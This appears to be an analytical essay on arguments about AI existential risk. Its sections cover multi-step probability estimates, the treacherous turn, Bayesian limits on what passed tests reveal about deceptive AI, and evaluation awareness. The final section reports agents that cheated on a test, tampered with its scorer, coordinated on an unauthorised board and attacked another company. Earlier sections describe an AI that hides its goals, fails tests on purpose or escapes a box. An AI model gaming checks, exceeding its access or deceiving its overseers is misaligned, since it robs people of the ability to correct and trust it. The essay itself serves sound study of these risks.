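The success of one safeguard can also lead to the failure of another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody sees the need for a ban, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. By working the first time, oversight prevented the accident that might have led to a cultural plateau. They conclude that people should be ready to push for a ban when an accident happens, not that people should allow accidents.

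### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50 percent chance at each stage gave him about a 2 percent chance overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky uses this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple stage fallacy, making something look improbable by dividing it into many stages and giving each a moderate probability.

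Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, so one surprising result doesn't prove that an estimate was unreasonable. The mistake was to use 50 percent for all six stages, because a candidate who has got through five must be strong and should have a much better than even chance at the sixth. If the chances rose from 50 percent to 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95, the chance of passing all six would be 14 percent.

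Carlsmith accepts that his own estimate could suffer from this problem. Readers may not fully imagine that the earlier claims have turned out true. They may also be reluctant to give any claim a probability close to 100 percent, so each extra claim lowers the final probability even if it adds no real doubt. Someone who should be certain of all six claims, but never goes above 90 percent for any of them, would arrive at 53 percent.

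As a check, he rewrote the argument as three claims and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product is again about 5 percent. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was used to thinking in six steps and was trying to keep his figures consistent.

The superforecasters provide a better test. When they estimated the probability of the whole scenario directly, their median answer was 1 percent, five times what their figures for the six claims imply. The fallacy would produce such a gap. However, the medians for the six claims need not multiply to the median for the whole scenario, because the person with the median answer on one claim may be far from the median on another. The gap also doesn't show that the direct estimate was better.

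One commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought its estimate of 6 percent was too low, whatever the reasoning behind it. The estimate implies 94 percent confidence that such AI won't cause an existential catastrophe, and to this commenter the world looked like it was heading for one. He admitted that long study can justify confidence that something won't happen. For example, if an urn holds balls of seventeen colours, a person may be about 94 percent sure that the next one won't be magenta. The dispute is therefore about whether the catastrophe really requires several doubtful things to happen.

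Dividing a question into parts can also correct mistakes. Another commenter said that good forecasters often do this because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. War seems likely when two countries quarrel, until someone lists the steps that would have to happen first. Carlsmith adds that using few premises can hide how much an argument assumes. Critics who find six steps misleading still have to judge how likely the whole scenario is, and they may make mistakes that are harder to see.

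*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's way of dividing the question may push readers towards low estimates of the risk. Carlsmith asks what it would take for a catastrophe to happen, but we could instead ask what it would take to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. If that required eight things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones did, the chance of success would be only 17 percent.

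So the method tends to make an outcome look improbable when it requires everything on the list, whether that outcome is safe or dangerous. The survival stories can be misused in the same way, because destruction requires all of them to fail. Splitting the moderate optimist's four stories into eight, each still with an even chance, would cut the risk from 6.25 percent to 0.4 percent without any new evidence about AI.

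### Checkpoints on the way to disaster

A popular argument for optimism is that a catastrophe would require many steps, and people could intervene at any of them. Swoboda and colleagues (2025) call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, and try to state it more carefully than its supporters in the media have. It can sound very convincing, because if there are ten independent checkpoints, each with only a 30 percent chance of stopping the disaster, the chance that none of them stops it is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 percent.

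Carlsmith takes this hope seriously. He expects people to see smaller failures before a catastrophe, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and to respond with recalls, new laws and international agreements. People have held back technologies before. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries, and ethical objections have prevented the cloning of humans.

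But he also describes several ways one problem could disable many checkpoints. If AI improves very quickly, people will have little time to learn from each failure. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release and rebel only when that was worth the risk, so nobody would see a reason to stop it beforehand. Even if everyone knew about the danger, a company that used safer systems could lose to a less cautious rival, because those systems might cost more or be less capable.

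As with Hanania's reasons for safety, adding more checkpoints doesn't help if one cause could make them all fail, so the argument needs evidence that no single cause is likely to do so. A checkpoint also helps only if someone is able and willing to act on the danger it reveals.

We also can't lower Carlsmith's estimate to account for the checkpoints, because he has already allowed for them. They are among his reasons for giving only a 65 percent chance of a trillion dollars of damage, and a 40 percent chance of that damage growing into the disempowerment of humanity. The superforecasters gave 25 and 5 percent, which implies that they have much more faith that people will contain the damage.

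### Are such numbers worth using?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should ignore these estimates. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say we have no good way to measure anyone's skill at judging such rare and unfamiliar events.

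*What Are the Odds?* makes a related distinction between risk, where we know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and deeper kinds of uncertainty. We may not know what our choices would lead to, or whether we have thought of all the relevant possibilities, and a single percentage can hide this uncertainty.

Carlsmith's own account partly supports the critics. He reports that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent "depending on my mood". He also says that he mostly talks about AI risk with people who are worried about it, which may distort his judgement, and that visions of the future as specific as his are usually wrong. Some of the superforecasters' answers are also puzzling. They gave an 80 percent chance that people will be able to build Carlsmith's planning systems by 2070, but only a 40 percent chance of AGI by then. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith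 isn't sure that's enough to explain the gap.

Track records help with some of these doubts. If a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of a hundred unrelated events and none of them happens, we can be fairly sure that the true chance of each wasn't 5 percent, because then there would have been only a 0.6 percent chance that none happened. But this is evidence of her skill only at the kind of question she has answered. Superforecasters earn their reputations on questions that are settled within months or a few years, and Carlsmith doubts how far their skill extends to forecasts about 2070. Forecasts of human extinction can never produce a useful track record, because people can check them only if extinction hasn't happened.

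Carlsmith replies that vague words have the same problems but make them harder to see. Two people who both call the risk "significant" may mean 1 percent and 50 percent and never find out that they disagree. With figures for each step, we can see that he and the superforecasters differ mainly over whether people would contain the damage, and argue about that. He also points out that we bet on the future whenever we act, even if we make no forecast. A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide how much caution is worthwhile.

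Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no policy should depend on whether the risk is 5 percent or 7, but bounds need less precision than point estimates. Multiplying the lower of the two figures for each claim in the first table gives 0.1 percent, and multiplying the higher gives 10 percent. A reader can use these as bounds on the risk by this route only if she thinks the right figure for every claim lies between Carlsmith's and the superforecasters'. She then needs a better estimate to support a safety measure that is worth taking only at a risk of 10 percent, but not one that is worth taking even at 0.1 percent.

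## Can evidence confirm or refute these arguments?

Developers could test whether an AI is dangerous by keeping it in a sealed environment, often called a box, and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times in realistic situations. Bostrom warns that a machine with harmful goals might also behave well in the box in order to be released. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this warning to an argument that some religious philosophers use to defend belief in God.

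Sceptical theists are responding to the argument that pointless suffering is evidence against God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only where some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe described a deer that dies in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its pain seems to serve no greater good, so Rowe concluded that it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reply that people know only a small part of what is good and evil, and of how one depends on the other, so our failure to see a reason for the deer's pain doesn't show that God has none.

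Danaher thinks Bostrom blocks the same kind of inference. Critics reason that if an AI seems friendly in repeated tests, it probably is friendly. Bostrom replies that the AI may have plans too long and clever for us to recognise. Both replies rely on the gap between human minds and a far greater one.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (excerpted online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*), Bostrom imagines years in which better AI keeps making machines safer. Smarter driverless cars have fewer accidents, and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". Researchers then test a new, more general AI in a confined environment, and its behaviour improves as they make it more intelligent. When they let it out, it destroys them. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while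 it is weak but suddenly acts on its own goals once it is strong enough.

*Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum website, explains that the best way for an AI to achieve its goals can change as it becomes more capable, even if the goals stay the same. A weak AI can get more by cooperating and trading with people, who could otherwise shut it down or alter its goals. Past a certain level of ability, it can take what it wants and resist human control.

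Bostrom suggests that an AI might fail difficult tests on purpose to avoid alarming people with its progress. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way and let its developers scrap it, if it expected them to draw the wrong lesson and build a successor with similar goals.

In another variation, the AI has no plan to deceive anyone at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and while it is weak it can do this only by answering questions well, being pleasant and earning money. Later it realises that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal better. If it isn't yet strong enough to overcome opposition, it keeps the idea to itself. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong during the early tests, because the AI had not yet planned any deception.

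The treacherous turn weakens one reason for thinking that an AI's goals are harmless, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect harmful goals. The deliberate version also requires a lot of the AI, which must have goals that conflict with ours, realise that people would stop it if they knew about those goals, and hide its intentions for as long as necessary from people who are looking for them.

### Two opposite conclusions

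Danaher points out that, by this reasoning, an AI that could hide its intelligence as well as its goals might have done so already. For example, Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions on an American quiz show, could have been hiding their abilities until people trusted them with roads and hospitals. Bostrom allows that there may be a brief chance to catch such a machine, after it first thinks of deceiving people and before it decides to hide that thought, but nobody had been monitoring Watson for such thoughts.

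Critics of sceptical theism make a similar point. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. For all she knows, the child's suffering serves some greater good, so it seems she ought to be unsure whether to help. The critics take this as a reason for her to give up the principle that makes her unsure, not as a reason to walk away.

One conclusion Danaher considers is that the treacherous turn commits people to absurd beliefs, so Bostrom should abandon or revise the idea. Engineers constantly infer how a machine will behave from how it has behaved, and so far this has worked reasonably well. Nobody lives as if tomorrow's sunrise were in doubt, even though David Hume argued that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise again. Danaher suspects that the debate about AI uses an "absurdly low modal standard", under which outlandish scenarios gain great practical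 importance merely because a superintelligence might be able to bring them about.

The other conclusion is that people should worry more than Bostrom does. Perhaps his scenarios seem outlandish only because we are used to what beings like us can do. In that case we should stop all AI research and hope that no existing machine has already made the treacherous turn. Years of benefits from an AI would not reassure us, since they might be part of a longer plan. Danaher adds that we have less evidence about an AI than theists have about God. If God created everything, everything we experience is evidence about God's intentions, but we observe a boxed AI only in contrived conditions. Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions, and asks people in the debate to settle which standard of possibility they are using.

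The doubt about AI differs from Hume's doubt, which applies to every regularity in nature, because an AI, unlike the sun, could have a reason to behave reliably until we depend on it and then stop. It is more like the doubt people have about anyone who gains by seeming trustworthy. Kim Philby, for example, ran the anti-Soviet section of British intelligence while he was spying for the Soviet Union. His good record was poor evidence of his loyalty, because a spy would also have wanted a good record.

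It doesn't follow that employers should suspect everyone equally, because suspicion is reasonable to the extent that there is evidence of a motive and of the skill to hide it. Treachery by IBM's Watson was conceivable, but nobody had any reason to expect it, because IBM's engineers built Watson to answer quiz questions and it had no means of making or carrying out a plan that lasted for years.

Someone who takes the treacherous turn seriously can therefore reject both of Danaher's conclusions. We need evidence about a machine's goals, knowledge and skills to judge how probable a scenario is, not only whether it is possible. Danaher says that a 5 or 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe may be high enough to take seriously, but that an infinitesimal one is not.

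### Is AI too different for precedents to matter?

Some critics make the broader complaint that people who fear AI answer every reassuring precedent by saying that AI is different. When critics point out that new technologies have usually spread slowly, the reply is that a superintelligence would find a way round the obstacles, and the failure of most past predictions of doom is set aside because they weren't about superintelligence. No fact about existing machines then seems able to count against a claim about a machine that nobody has built.

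These critics often appeal to another of Hume's views, that people learn what causes what from experience and not from reasoning alone. Nobody has experience of superintelligence. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so the critics doubt that anyone can work out the effects of an unprecedented machine just by thinking about it.

This is a good objection to people who say only that AI is different, but some differences are specific enough to check. Electricity and television couldn't do the work of an engineer or a lawyer, so their history is a poor guide to what would happen if a machine could. Researchers can measure how much of that work an AI can do, as they already have with forecasting and persuasion. They can also test whether it makes long plans, or behaves differently when given signs that nobody is watching. Like Cowen's agnosticism, the critics'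 principle counts equally against confident optimism and confident pessimism.

Probability theory offers a way to tell whether a belief has become immune to evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that an AI is deceptive, and let E be the event that investigators catch it deceiving them. Then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an AI is dangerous. She also thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catching it in a deception, which would raise her estimate to 90 percent. If she doesn't catch it, her estimate has to fall to about 12 percent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20 percent. People break this rule when they treat deception as proof that an AI is dangerous and the absence of deception as proof that it is cunning.

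Her estimate may fall only slightly, though. If she had only a 1 percent chance of catching the AI, finding nothing would lower her estimate to about 19 percent. So someone who is barely reassured by clean results may be reasoning correctly, if there are grounds to think the investigation would probably have missed any deception.

### How much does passing a test count?

A reader in the online discussion *Making your mental contents look innocuous while maintaining their semantic content* makes a related objection to Danaher, who seems to assume that each test gives independent information about whether an AI is safe. Passing a test shows only that the AI does the right thing in tests, and an unsafe AI that is good at mimicking safety would do that too. However many tests an AI passes, confidence in its safety can't exceed 1 minus the initial probability that it is unsafe and mimicking safety.

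The actual limit is usually lower. Suppose a developer starts out thinking her AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, a 30 percent chance of being openly unsafe, and a 20 percent chance of being deceptive. A safe or deceptive AI passes every test, while an openly unsafe one has an even chance of passing each test. After ten passes, she can almost rule out an openly unsafe AI, but the results don't help her distinguish a safe AI from a deceptive one. Her confidence that the AI is safe has risen to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71 percent, and more passes won't raise it further. The probability that the AI is deceptive has also risen, from 20 percent to 29 percent.

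A real mimic might make mistakes. The table gives the developer's confidence that her AI is safe if it passes every test.

| How often a deceptive AI fails a test | After 10 tests | After 100 tests | After 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Once in 1,000 | 72% | 73% | 87% |
| Once in 100 | 73% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

If a deceptive AI fails even occasionally, a long series of tests can be very informative. How often it fails depends partly on how well it recognises tests. Suppose it misbehaves in a tenth of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, it fails one test in 100, and the developer can have little doubt that her AI is safe if it passes 1,000 tests. If a deceptive AI recognises 99 percent, it fails only one in 1,000, and the same number of passes leaves her 87 percent confident.

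These calculations assume that the AI recognises each test independently. If all 1,000 tests share a feature that reveals they are tests, a deceptive AI might pass every one, and the developer would be back at 71 percent.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that language models notice when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues found that models' judgements of whether a scenario was authentic correlated strongly with human judgements. They also identified features that reveal a test, including specialised vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. In 2024 Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude 3 Opus, spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested during an information retrieval task.

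This doesn't show that the models are deceptive, because a safe AI may recognise a test as easily as a deceptive one. If both are equally likely to notice, noticing is no reason for suspicion, but it makes passing the test less reassuring. Researchers could learn more by comparing what a system does when it thinks it is being tested with what it does when it thinks the situation is real.

One contributor to the online discussion suggests setting a trap by giving a boxed AI the overriding goal of obtaining a secret code that makes it print "I Win" and shut down. The AI could get the code only by breaking out of the box or persuading someone to hand it over, so an AI capable of escaping would reveal this harmlessly. Another contributor objects that the AI might first arrange for something to switch it back on so that it could win again. Even if the trap showed that an AI with this artificial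 goal could escape, it would not show whether an ordinary AI would want to.

Early failures could also provide evidence. A third contributor suspects that harmful thoughts are very hard to disguise without losing their content, particularly for a machine that has only just become intelligent enough to try. If so, the first deceptive AIs will probably make mistakes, and developers who look for these mistakes may discover the problem while the machines are still weak. This is less likely if AI ability increases very quickly, or if the first deceptive AI has already learned to conceal its reasoning.

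The developer cannot work out her starting probability of deception from passed tests, however many there are. If she had begun with 1 percent for a perfect mimic, 30 percent for an openly unsafe AI and 69 percent for a safe one, a long series of passes would have left her almost 99 percent confident that the AI was safe. She has to get her starting figure from elsewhere, such as arguments about scheming or studies of how training shapes goals.

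### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

Some claims about the limits of machines are old enough to compare with what machines have done since. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. If this is true of every machine, no machine will ever form a harmful plan that nobody gave it.

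Turing (1950) replied that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to think the engine could originate anything, but didn't show that it couldn't. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could imitate any other digital machine, including one that learned, if such a machine was possible.

Turing also considered a variant of the objection, that machines can never surprise us. He replied that they often surprised him, because he rarely worked out carefully what to expect. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Someone who has written every line of a program may still not know what it will do.

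Alan Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the rest. Trying every number, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years. Anyone who tests an AI only by watching its behavior faces the same problem, although most programs are less erratic than one designed to be unpredictable.

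Later programs support Turing's answer to Lovelace, that machines can surprise their makers. In Langosco's experiments, for example, a program ran past the coin to the end of the level, though nobody had told it to. Lovelace's objection therefore can't justify an upper bound on the danger. Turing's answer doesn't support a lower bound either, because a machine can surprise its makers without harming them.

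Turing thought that people who said a machine could never be kind, learn from experience or do something new were mostly generalising from the machines they had seen, which had little storage and narrow purposes. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. People who assume that far more capable machines will share the good behaviour or the faults of today's machines may be making the same mistake.

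### What Dreyfus got right

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Dreyfus (1965) compared such predictions with the results. The chess program Simon had helped write had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. With two years left for Simon's prediction, Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

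Besides reporting on existing programs, Dreyfus argued that there were limits to what digital computers could ever do. He divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought computers could handle simple association, such as translating word by word, and simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses. He called everyday activities such as using a natural language "totally intractable". The fourth area was formal tasks too large to calculate completely, such as chess, where he thought computers could make only limited progress.

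He argued that human chess players notice what matters without examining every possibility, and make an idea such as "danger" only as precise as the position requires. He thought a program that relied on fixed definitions would play crudely, while one that tried to consider every consequence would loop without ever making a move.

In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it didn't need a human sense of the board. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the computer scientist Seymour Papert had accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could do the job because he couldn't imagine how one could work.

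Yet Dreyfus was right about much. Simon's predicted date was 30 years too early. Progress in translation and problem-solving slowed after early successes, and programs built from explicit rules never mastered everyday language. Dreyfus also expected a chess player using a computer to calculate variations to be formidable, and such teams later were.

Dreyfus was partly right about what would work instead. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who thought that pattern recognition and translation might require a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities, and whose individual components had no simple, describable function. This is close to a description of a modern neural network. Dreyfus concluded that such a machine could not be digital, but engineers run neural networks on digital computers. Turing's point about universal computers had already allowed for this. People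 dispute benchmark scores, but language models handle ordinary language far better than "totally intractable" would suggest.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studies Dreyfus's criticism as one of five cases. *AI prediction case study 2* classifies his methods as philosophical argument, non-expert judgement and the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases have gone. His outside view of the field has held up better than his argument about digital machines, and it supports the sceptic's premise that AI research can stall for decades after early success. His mistake about chess counts against the premise that a machine must work as people do to match them. Neither is evidence about whether a machine that matched people would be dangerous.

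### Have machines misread plain instructions?

Arguments for danger can also be checked against what has happened. If stories like the one about the dopamine drip are predictions that very capable machines will misunderstand ordinary requests, they have been poor ones. A person who asks a language model how to cheer up a friend will probably get suggestions such as a phone call or a walk, not brain surgery.

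But Bostrom's story about the sponsor doesn't depend on a misunderstanding, so the success of language models isn't evidence against the premise that training might give an AI a different goal from the one people intended. A machine that understands a rule and breaks it anyway would be evidence for that premise.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running programs, were meant to be working separately on computer security problems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research,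 which studies AI safety.

In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack. The investigators read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks, or access they could share. The agents often tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

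The incident supports the premise that a machine can understand a rule without being motivated to follow it. Many agents worried that the scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious, so they evidently knew it was against the rules. The incident also supports a modest form of instrumental convergence. The agents attacked another company without being asked, because they thought it would help them with a narrow goal. They also worked together, which illustrates how AIs can gain power through numbers.

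The incident provides much less support for the treacherous turn. The agents didn't spend months behaving well while they waited for a better opportunity, and they wrote down their reasons where investigators could later read them. Most of them were trying to do well on a test, which is very different from wanting control over humanity's future. The incident also doesn't show that machines with more ambitious goals would succeed. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, pointed out an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

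The 700 agents are not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they shared their discoveries and most of the activity came from a single internal model. Another model produced roughly 5 percent. If one agent's idea spread to the rest, the case is closer to a single observation of how the main model behaves under pressure.

The evidence about motives has limits too. Written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences a model's behaviour. The investigators mainly studied a single week, although OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. People can investigate only the incidents they detect, so the rarity of attempts to deceive humans in this case is weak evidence about more careful systems elsewhere.

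Other cases make it harder to dismiss the attack as peculiar to one company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and says that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. Such investigations could help replace the assumption that an AI's goals are random with evidence about the goals that training produces.

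Even strong evidence of this kind may have a limited effect on estimates of catastrophe. If these incidents led someone to raise Carlsmith's probability for his third claim, about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways, from 40 to 60 percent, his overall estimate would rise from about 5 to about 8 percent. Raising the superforecasters' probability by the same proportion, from 58 to 87 percent, would increase their overall estimate only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, because they expect people to contain the damage. The failure to keep the agents isolated is some evidence against relying on safeguards, but the harm was far less than a trillion dollars, and Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first.
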